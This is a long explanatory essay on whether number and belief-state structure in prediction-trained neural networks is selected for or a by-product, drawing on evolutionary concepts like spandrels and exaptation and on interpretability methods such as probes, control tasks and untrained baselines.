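# Do neural networks trained on prediction acquire mathematical structure, and is it selected for?

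## What does it mean to say that a network's number structure was selected for?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using data. In networks trained only to predict text or process images, researchers often find what looks like mathematical structure, such as number words arranged in order of size, circles on which numbers with the same last digit share a place, and units that respond most to four objects and less to three or five. Engineers didn't build this structure in, and nothing in the training data marked it as a goal. It may be there because it improved the network's predictions, or it may be a by-product of how engineers wired the network, of regularities in the data, or of some other feature that improved the predictions. Biologists have argued for decades over whether to explain features of animals'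 bodies and minds in the same two ways, and their vocabulary can be applied to networks with some changes.

### Prediction training and three kinds of number structure

Prediction training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error at predicting a withheld part of its data. A language model predicts the next token, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, or a group of digits. The model first replaces each token with a learned vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to combine them with information from earlier tokens, producing new vectors called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

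The loss is the measure of error. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, averaged over the text. Suppose the text runs "a year has 12" and continues with "months". A model that gave "months" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token; at a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average in small steps. It computes for every weight the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a short way downhill:

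θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The weights start random. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview with the language-model researcher Naomi Saphra, puts the number of small adjustments in the trillions. Image networks learn the same way, except that the withheld part is often a label such as "cat".

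The formula for the loss has no term for number, so number affects training only through the probabilities the network predicts. Three kinds of number structure still appear in trained networks.

The first kind of number structure is order and magnitude. The network's vectors for 1, 2, 3 and so on lie in sequence along a direction or curve, and position along it corresponds to the number's size.

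Another kind concerns residues, the remainders left after division. For example, 17 has residue 7 modulo 10. A network can encode residues by placing each number n at the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T) on a circle. With a period T of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 land on the same point, and 8 lies next to it. Both coordinates rise and fall periodically as n increases, and researchers call such components Fourier features.

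The last kind is a count of things in the input. It may be the numerosity of an image (the number of objects perceived without counting) or the number of characters so far in a line of text. The network's inputs may never include a numeral.

A network's number structures may not all have the same explanation. Representing numbers on a circle of period 10 puts 7 and 87 at the same point, while a coarse representation of magnitude can't distinguish 86 from 87. Training would therefore favor these two structures on different tasks.

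### Spandrels

The best-known name for a by-product in this sense is "spandrel", a term from architecture. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the habit of treating each feature of an organism as natural selection's best solution to some problem. Their example was St Mark's in Venice, where a dome stands on rounded arches that meet at right angles. This design leaves four tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. The spaces exist because the dome rests on arches, and mosaic artists made use of them by filling each one with an evangelist above and a river below. The pictures fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made for them.

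Gould and Lewontin criticised standards of evidence as much as theory, because someone can always tell a story in which a trait helps its owner. In one of their examples, a biologist named Barash put a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. On the first occasion the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser degree, their own mates, and they were much less aggressive on the later ones. Barash read the decline as an adaptation against cuckoldry, because that danger ends once the eggs are laid. But the males might have recognised the dummy, and Barash had not run the obvious check of showing it for the first time after laying. It is similarly easy to think of reasons why representing the order of numbers would help a model predict prices or dates, but even a sound reason may not be why the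 model represents that order.

The metaphor itself was also criticized. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, responded to it as rhetoric. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, recounts the architectural objections. The surfaces under the dome are properly called "pendentives", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett claimed that brackets, or small arches across the corners, could have held the dome up instead. If the builders had such options, the surfaces look as if they were chosen to do a job. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that the by-products he and Lewontin had in mind were the number and rough shape of the spaces, which result no matter what job the surfaces perform. He also widened the term to cover any "spaces left over". His biological examples included the umbilicus,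 a hollow in the shell where some snails brood their young, and the shoulder hump of the giant Irish deer.

Gould's reply holds only for a given design. A dome set on four arches inevitably produces four triangles, but a dome supported some other way need not. The same condition applies to the claim that a structure in a network is a by-product. A circle may be unavoidable with one architecture and dataset but absent if either changes.

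A by-product can also be large and useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports an evolutionary model in which selection directly targets the number of mature ovarian follicles, and the hominin brain expands as a by-product. This is a surprising result about a model, but it shows why the definition leaves usefulness open. Whether a trait was selected for depends on what explains its presence, and a useful trait can be present for reasons other than its usefulness.

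### Exaptation

A by-product that has become useful can be called an exaptation. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term in *Exaptation* after noticing that biologists used "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for its present role and for any feature that now helps, whatever its history. They kept "adaptation" for the first sense and used "exaptation" for useful features that selection did not build for their present use. An exaptation may have begun as an adaptation for something else, or as no adaptation at all. Darwin had already described an example. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull ease birth and may be indispensable to it, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have them too.

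Their account of feathers, which they offered as a common scenario without vouching for it, shows how the two processes alternate. Feathers arise as an adaptation for insulation. They then happen to help a small running animal catch insects, and selection enlarges them on the arms for that purpose. The enlarged feathers later prove useful for flight. At every stage selection modifies a structure that existed for another reason, so a single wing contains both exaptations and adaptations. In networks, the corresponding term is co-opted structure, meaning structure that arose for one reason and was later put to another use. If the statistics of text leave a rough circle in the embeddings, and a later layer then learns to do arithmetic with it, the circle is co-opted, while the machinery that uses it may be a product of selection in the full sense. It would then be wrong to describe that network's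 number structure as a whole as either selected for or not selected for.

### Selection of and selection for

Even when selection has clearly occurred, we still have to say what it selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with his son's toy in his 1984 essay *Force and disposition in evolutionary theory*. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from each disc to the one below. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom, the next smallest to the level above, and so on. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are black. There was selection of the black balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but there was selection for smallness alone, because only their size let them through the holes.

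*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait when organisms with it have a higher average fitness, for whatever reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that claims about selection for a trait need either a mind that chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. Sober replies that the facts about causes are enough. Fodor had granted this for a device that sorts marbles through round holes. Although all the round marbles in his example are red, the device sorts for roundness, not redness, because the holes would also let a round green marble through.

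Many properties of numbers are correlated. Suppose that smaller numbers are more common in some body of text. A network that orders numerals by size then also orders them roughly by frequency. The claim that training selected this ordering is true whether we describe it as an ordering by size or by frequency, so it isn't very informative. A more specific claim is that training selected the ordering because it helps the network compare quantities. That could be false even if training selected the ordering because it helps the network predict how often words occur.

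### Origin and maintenance

A trait can arise for one reason and persist for another. Biologists call selection that spreads a new variant positive, and selection that weeds out damage to an existing trait purifying. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance*, use this distinction to separate rival meanings of "function". On the strong selected-effect account, a trait has a function only if positive selection for some effect established it and selection for that effect, positive or purifying, still acts on it. A weaker account requires only that purifying selection acts on the trait now and has done so for some time, whatever the trait's origin. The causal-role account is the weakest, and counts any contribution to the working of a larger system as a function. The strong sense implies the weak one, and the weak one implies a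 causal role, but neither converse holds. Brunet et al. use "relic" for a trait that selection once favoured and no longer does.

Allen and Bekoff (1994), a philosopher and a student of animal behaviour, concluded that biology has room for both the historical notion and the causal-role one. That seems right, as long as nobody confuses the two. The dispute over ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, shows the danger. The project's publicity said that 80.4% of the human genome consists of "functional elements", but critics replied that the project had recorded biochemical activity without testing whether the activity made any difference to the organism. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives a simpler example. The sounds of a heartbeat have intricate structure and predict physical exertion, but they are a by-product of the pumping. The same may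 be true of a "manifold", a smooth curve or surface in the space of neural activity along which some quantity varies. Being able to read a number off a manifold does not show that the brain, or an artificial network, uses that number.

Brunet and colleagues also explain why evidence that selection maintains a trait doesn't show how the trait originated. William Paley, who thought that God designed the eye, could agree that blinding an animal harms it, because losing an eye does the same damage whether the eye was designed or evolved. Likewise, if an engineer wired a number line into a network by hand and the network came to depend on it, removing it would worsen the network's predictions. In biology, selection can also come to maintain a feature that began as neutral. An extra interaction between molecules arises by chance and makes no difference. Other parts then change in ways that would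 be harmful without it, and from then on selection preserves it.

The distinction has a simple form in training. Write θ* for the weights near the end, when the loss has almost stopped falling, and disturb them by a small amount δ. The loss becomes approximately

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and measures its curvature. If the disturbance damages a structure that predictions depend on, the loss rises and the next gradient step, −ηHδ, pushes the weights back. Training is then maintaining the structure. If the loss is flat in that direction, nothing restores the structure, and random variation between batches may slowly wear it away. None of this depends on how the weights first reached θ*.

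### The definition, and three sources of by-products

A structure in a network was selected for if training established or kept it because it had a particular effect that lowered the loss. A claim of selection must therefore specify the effect and whether it explains why the structure was established or why it was kept. "Because" is causal here, as in Sober, meaning that without the effect, training would not have produced the structure or would not have kept it. A structure is a by-product if its presence can be explained without any such benefit. The next section covers experiments that could establish either conclusion.

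One of the three main sources of by-products of training is the network's architecture and initial weights. If a network with random weights already shows a structure, training did not create that structure, though it may have sharpened or preserved it.

Number structure can also come from the statistics of the data. Nearby numbers tend to appear in similar contexts, such as ages, prices or page numbers. A model that gives similar vectors to tokens with similar contexts will put 6 closer to 7 than to 60, even if nothing in the model compares quantities. This order is hard to classify because matching tokens to their contexts lowers the loss. Training selected the vectors for predicting the surrounding words, and those vectors also put the numbers in order. With respect to fitting contexts, the order is therefore part of what training selected for, but it is a by-product with respect to arithmetic.

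The remaining source is correlation inside the network, where one weight affects several features at once. Gould and Lewontin suggested something similar for the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, which probably shrank as a developmental correlate of a growing head and hind limbs. In a network the calculus shows how it happens. Let a weight θ influence a feature A, which improves predictions, and a feature B, which no later layer reads. By the chain rule,

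∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂θ) + (∂L/∂B)(∂B/∂θ)

and the second product is zero, because B has no effect on the loss. The step in θ is due entirely to A. B nevertheless changes by about (∂B/∂θ) times that step. After many such steps B may be a conspicuous structure, easy to find and easy to read, with no benefit of its own behind it. Or some later layer may have begun to read it, at which point ∂L/∂B stops being zero and co-option has started.

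In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes a feature that looked necessary but wasn't. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When experimenters prevented these neurons from forming during training, performance improved. Saphra suggests that the neurons may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early and no longer matter. The result shows that the network didn't need them, but they may still have lowered the loss when they formed, since a feature can help early in training and hurt later.

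### Gradient descent beside natural selection

How much of this depends on training being a kind of selection? The closest formal comparison comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation, from evolutionary theory, splits the change in a population's average trait value into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

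Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, scaled to average one. The covariance term is the change due to fitter variants becoming more common, and the expectation term is the change due to trait values changing. If half of a population has a trait value of 0 and a fitness of 0.8, the other half has a trait value of 1 and a fitness of 1.2, and offspring match their parents, then the average trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This change of 0.1 equals the covariance.

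Frank rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, fitness rises by 0.4 per unit of the trait, the variance is 0.25, and the product is again 0.1. With many traits and some additional terms, this becomes his general law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M rescales the step in each direction. The bias b includes influences such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the matrix of trait variances and covariances in the population. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size, which is the same in every direction, and f is the downhill slope of the loss. So in both processes, the parameters move in proportion to how much a small change would improve performance, regardless of what larger changes would do.

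The likeness is real but limited. Frank describes the law as a notational partition of change and explicitly says it is not an empirical hypothesis. It would hold equally well for a network full of by-products and for one with none. It is useful here because it makes the differences clear.

Natural selection needs variation. If every animal in the example had a trait value of 1, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the trait, however steep the slope. Gradient descent can change a single set of weights because it calculates the slope directly, without comparing how different individuals fare. Some training methods do use a population. Frank discusses evolution strategies, which sample many sets of parameters, score them and shift towards the best. He also regards the batch in stochastic gradient descent as a quasi-population, but only the data vary within a batch, since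 every example is run through the same network.

The steps of gradient descent are also directed. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas each gradient step points towards lower loss on the current batch. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight as if the other weights were fixed, but then changes them all at once, possibly billions of them. Estimates of how much each weight lowered the loss are therefore accurate only for very small steps. Even accurate estimates would apply to individual weights, while a circle or a number line is spread over a great many of them, each of which may also serve other features.

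Philosophers disagree on whether such a process can give anything a function. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, extends selected-effect functions beyond reproduction. He argues that trial-and-error learning and the selective survival of synapses in a developing brain also confer functions, because in each case one item persists while its competitors disappear. He still requires a population in which this happens, and ordinary gradient descent probably doesn't have one. He rejects a looser view, on which a trait's past effects need only contribute to its continued existence. The definition used here for networks is closer to that view. But Sober's definition compares a trait with alternatives that exist in the population, and a single training run contains none. We therefore have to train other networks differently and compare against those.

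## Does good prediction require mathematical structure?

Training can select for a structure only if that structure lowers the loss. Some structures provably do, because no predictor can reach the lowest possible loss without them. The proof comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. A source with only two symbols is enough to show how the proof works.

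### The Even Process

The Even Process emits a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length, as in 0110011110. It has two hidden states, A and B. From A it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, with probability 1/2 each. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. A predictor receives the symbols but not the states.

Suppose first that the predictor knows only how common each symbol is. The source is in A two-thirds of the time, because half of its steps from A lead to B and every step from B leads back. The share of 1s is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the average loss is

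−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.918 bits per symbol

A bit is the loss on a fair coin toss, which is 0.69 in natural logarithms.

Remembering the last symbol helps a little. After a 0 the source must be in A, so the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss is 1 bit. After a 1 the source is equally likely to be in A or B, so another 1 follows with probability 3/4 and the average loss is 0.811 bits. Since a third of the symbols are 0s, the overall loss is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits.

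The best predictor tracks whether the current run of 1s has even or odd length. If the length is even (counting no run as zero), the source is in A and the loss on the next symbol is 1 bit. If it is odd, the source is in B, the next symbol must be 1, and the loss is zero. The source is in A two-thirds of the time, so the average loss is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits per symbol. No predictor can do better, because all the remaining loss comes from the source's random choice of symbol in A.

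Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove the general version. They put two pasts in the same group, or causal state, when both give the same probabilities for the entire future. The causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and any other set of states that predicts as well needs at least as much memory. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish all pasts that give different probabilities for the future. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) adds that the entropy rate, the loss that even the best predictor incurs, can be calculated directly from the causal states. The 0.667 above was calculated this way.

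*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) measures memory by the entropy of the causal states, which is 0.918 bits for the Even Process. This matches the first loss figure only because both describe a split of one-third to two-thirds.

Predicting real text has similar requirements. If the lines have a fixed width, for example, the best prediction of a line break depends on how many characters are already on the line.

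Applying the theorem to a trained network takes two further premises. One is that training brings the network so close to the optimum that it must make the distinctions. The other is that the network makes them with a compact structure, such as a single parity value that flips with every 1. The Even Process shows that neither premise is safe. A predictor that sees only a fixed window of recent symbols goes wrong only when the window is full of 1s, and such windows become rare as the window grows:

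| What the predictor uses | Loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Frequencies alone | 0.918 |
| Last symbol | 0.874 |
| Last 2 symbols | 0.792 |
| Last 4 symbols | 0.730 |
| Last 10 symbols | 0.675 |
| Parity of the current run | 0.667 |

Each further pair of symbols halves the gap to the optimum, so at twenty symbols the gap is about 0.0002 bits. The predictor could also use a list of rules: after one 1, expect another; after two, expect a coin toss; after three, expect another; and so on. Only about one block in a million, counting empty blocks, reaches forty 1s, so a list up to forty would almost always be right. It would distinguish the pasts that call for different predictions without representing parity in any one place.

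### Belief states in transformers

A predictor that joins the Even Process midway can't know the state at first. The best it can do is assign each state a probability and revise the probabilities as symbols arrive. These probabilities make up its belief state, and Bayes' rule gives the revision:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the Even Process, the probability of A starts at 2/3, drops to 1/2 after a 1, returns to 2/3 after another 1, and keeps alternating until a 0 shows that the source is in A. After that it is always 1 or 0. The possible belief states are four points on a line. With three hidden states, the belief states would lie in a triangle,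 often in an intricate pattern.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such patterns in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They trained a small transformer to predict the output of Mess3, a source that has three hidden states and whose belief states form a fractal. They fitted a linear probe, a regression from the network's 64-number activations to the correct belief state for each input. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

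The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. The belief states also became easier to recover as the loss fell. The fractal still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe recovered no structure.

Mess3 can't show whether a network represents belief states or only next-token probabilities, because the two carry the same information. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token probabilities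 poorly (0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token. Shai and colleagues explain that these distinctions may matter for later tokens, and the network couldn't use them then if it had discarded them.

The proof behind this explanation applies to recurrent networks, which carry all their information about earlier tokens forward in a single state. A transformer can look back at the tokens themselves, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the explanation extends to transformers. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly, but no linear probe can recover its belief states. So optimal prediction doesn't require the linear geometry, although training tends to produce it.

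*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which supports the idea that the geometry comes from the task. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to have been in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

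Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They overwrote the part of the activations that carried the belief state with a belief state from another string. The models' predictions moved towards what the inserted belief state implied and away from what the actual letters implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. A belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, so some of the shift may come from those probabilities alone. It is still unclear whether the other information in the belief state affects later predictions.

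They concede that a predictor using only a short window of recent symbols could match the models' accuracy. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the median matching window was about three to five symbols long, depending on the family of sources. For most sources, though, the activations held more information than such a window would supply. This makes it hard to say what training selected. It can't have selected belief states for these particular sources, which were probably not in the models' training data. At most it selected a general ability to infer hidden states from context, and the geometry for each new source follows from that ability.

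### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, dispute the premise that a model that predicts well must have learned the underlying state. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict their positions. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

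The researchers trained the network further on small datasets whose answers depended only on the Newtonian state, and tested how it extended those answers to new inputs. They didn't probe the activations because a probe may find quantities that the network doesn't use. A network that organised orbits by their Newtonian state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones. When they trained it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different "law" for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

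Another of their tests is closer to arithmetic. An agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, so its position is a running total of its moves. Vafa and colleagues scored how consistently a model gave the same answer to sequences ending at the same position, with 1 as perfect. Training on next-token prediction raised the transformer's score from 0.268 to 0.483, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 0.782. All the models' top predictions were always legal moves, but a model could pass that check without tracking the position, because staying put is legal everywhere.

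In the board game Othello, models tended to group different boards together when the same moves were legal on both. This conflicts with optimal prediction, because two such boards can lead to different legal moves later. A network that had discarded the difference between them would have a higher loss. But the difference may still be present in the activations without guiding what the network learns next, and the test used by Vafa and colleagues can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

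In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the setup caused the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover positions from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and that a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent distances precisely is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

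They then trained transformers directly on continuous coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that small errors would not compound. When the network was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When it was given just two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. The first network works like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second like Newton's explanation of them through forces.

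This reply defends part of the argument from optimal prediction. If the mass of the sun is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and the reverse is also true. Both descriptions group past observations in the same way, so computational mechanics gives no reason to expect one over the other. The model with the longer context represented ellipses and also had lower prediction error. A test that looks only for forces would miss this structure, even though it serves the same purpose in prediction.

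The Newtonian state also includes information that isn't needed to predict positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. A model could therefore ignore the mass and still predict positions well, but predict the force badly. This doesn't explain why the recovered formulas got the effect of distance wrong. Poor information about position is a more likely cause of that error.

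### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect prediction does not determine a network's internal structure, and that a network which makes the right distinctions need not make them compactly. Its evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks of the chosen pictures to make the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

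Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the bred skull network, starting from random weights and using gradient descent until it drew the same skull. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture, so they could inspect everything both networks computed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. In the trained copy, the layers hold irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, whereas in the copy it smears the image.

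They call the copy's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity several times over, and entangled, because features that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can agree on everything we observe and still differ once we intervene on them. The list of run lengths for the Even Process would be fractured, because it encodes one rule as forty separate cases.

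The two skull networks were also selected differently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that Picbreeder favoured networks whose small variations people found interesting, whereas gradient descent only reduced error. If so, visitors selected the bred network's orderly structure for its effect on later variants, which the loss on a single fixed picture doesn't measure.

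Lehman and Stanley tested whether the difference matters for further learning. One of their tasks was the function y = |x|. They built networks by hand in which a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. They then repeatedly trained both kinds on positive x alone, first towards a new slope and then back. The hand-built networks forgot much less about negative x, though a large enough jump in slope broke their symmetry too. So a compact structure can have benefits that the original loss doesn't measure. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second loss meant to encourage regular representations directly.

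Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the skull copy when they checked the directions in which its activations vary most, and when they changed its weights in random directions. These checks matter because neurons are only one set of axes for describing activations, and the copy might have looked orderly along others. A more serious worry about the skull comparison is that training on one picture does little to favor a general rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, but they think it might equally produce more fragments with a lower loss.

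Their evidence on number in language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly totalled three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but for three chickens, two ducks and four geese it gave ten instead of nine every time. They infer that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things, and cite work on the patchwork of heuristics that language models use in arithmetic. But a single mechanism would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number. GPT-4 gets the question right, which could mean that it uses one mechanism for all addition or only that its separate mechanisms cover more cases.

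Some evidence favours the defenders. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sources made of several parts. A network could represent every combination of the parts, which takes exponentially many dimensions as parts are added, or give each part its own separate set of directions, which takes far fewer. The transformers used separate directions when the parts were independent. Early in training, they tended to do so even when the parts were not independent and separation made predictions worse. So transformers trained by gradient descent don't always entangle parts that could be represented separately. But optimal prediction can't explain why training produces separate directions when they make predictions worse.

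### Direct fit

In *Direct Fit to Nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the broadest case that good prediction does not require compact structure. They argue that brains and artificial networks have so many adjustable connections, and so much experience to fit, that they can predict the world well without extracting its rules or modelling the source of their data. They describe both as using local computations to interpolate between examples, and compare this to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of underlying causes. In their view, observers often mistake the products of blind optimisation for ["elegant design principles"].

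Interpolation works when similar inputs need similar answers, as with neighbouring points on an orbit. Parity is close to the worst case for it. After a run of twenty or twenty-two 1s, the next symbol of the Even Process is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after twenty-one it is always 1, so averaging over neighbouring run lengths gives the wrong answer. A network that doesn't track parity has to learn each run length separately and will fail on runs longer than any in its training data, while one that flips a parity value at each 1 will predict those correctly too. Such long runs are so rare that the two networks have nearly the same training loss.

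The language models that Balcells and colleagues tested are harder to explain in this way. The models inferred the hidden states of sources that were almost certainly absent from their training text, so they can't have been interpolating between stored examples of those sources. A supporter of direct fit could answer that they interpolate between the many kinds of pattern in that text. That may be right, but a network that can interpolate between whole processes already represents a good deal about how those processes differ.

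## How can selected structure be told from a by-product?

Two networks can predict almost equally well and still work differently inside, so showing that a structure would be useful doesn't explain why a particular network has it. Explaining that takes experiments to test whether the structure is present, whether the network uses it now, whether training produced it because it lowered the loss, and whether training keeps it for that reason. Researchers developed most of the tests below on grammar and simple images, but the same logic applies to numbers.

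### Probing

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations carry information about some property. The experimenter fits the probe to predict the property from the activations, then checks whether it also succeeds on new inputs.

The probe itself may have done much of the learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

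A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. Its high score on parts of speech is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many random labels could have memorised much of the real task too. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the part-of-speech score only to 97.2%, but cut the random-label score to 80.6%.

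*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The control task gives a word the same label every time, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. The task is therefore fairly trivial memorisation that doesn't resemble natural language, and success at it may be weak evidence of how a probe handles the real task.

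The problem is worse for probes for number. Suppose each embedding has 1,000 coordinates and we fit a regression to the sizes of 100 numerals. The regression has more coefficients than data points, so it can almost always fit the sizes perfectly, even if we shuffle them among the numerals. Only accurate predictions for numerals left out of the fit are evidence that the embeddings encode size.

Even a well-controlled probe can find a property that doesn't help the network with its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help. Yet a probe on one of these networks identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network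 of the same design trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had already trained on text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the unrestricted data, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Tense may well have been selected for, but probably during the training of the word vectors, where it helps to predict neighbouring words. A claim of selection therefore has to specify the training run in which the selection happened.

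Networks retained some incidental information even without ready-made vectors. In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and randomly inserted a "c" into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information. A large network can apparently carry irrelevant information with little effect on its performance, so decodability is weak evidence of selection. A probe's failure is often more informative, although the network may encode the property in a form that the probe can't read.

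### The untrained baseline

The experimenter applies the same probe to the trained network and an untrained copy to separate what training created from what random weights already provide.

Linear probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture). They fed these images to an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network. A linear probe on its last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. The network's random filters distort an image, but different images usually still produce different activations.

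In one experiment, networks were trained to classify images by shape, texture or colour alone. The relevant feature became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless it could already be decoded perfectly there. The irrelevant features became harder to decode but stayed above chance. Comparing trained and untrained networks thus shows which features training enhanced and which it suppressed.

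Training may enhance a feature, making it easier to decode, without selecting for that feature itself. When a second feature matched the relevant one in 90% of images, it too became slightly easier to decode, perhaps only because of the correlation. Training can also suppress a useful feature. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training. In general, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which was also the order of their decodability before training.

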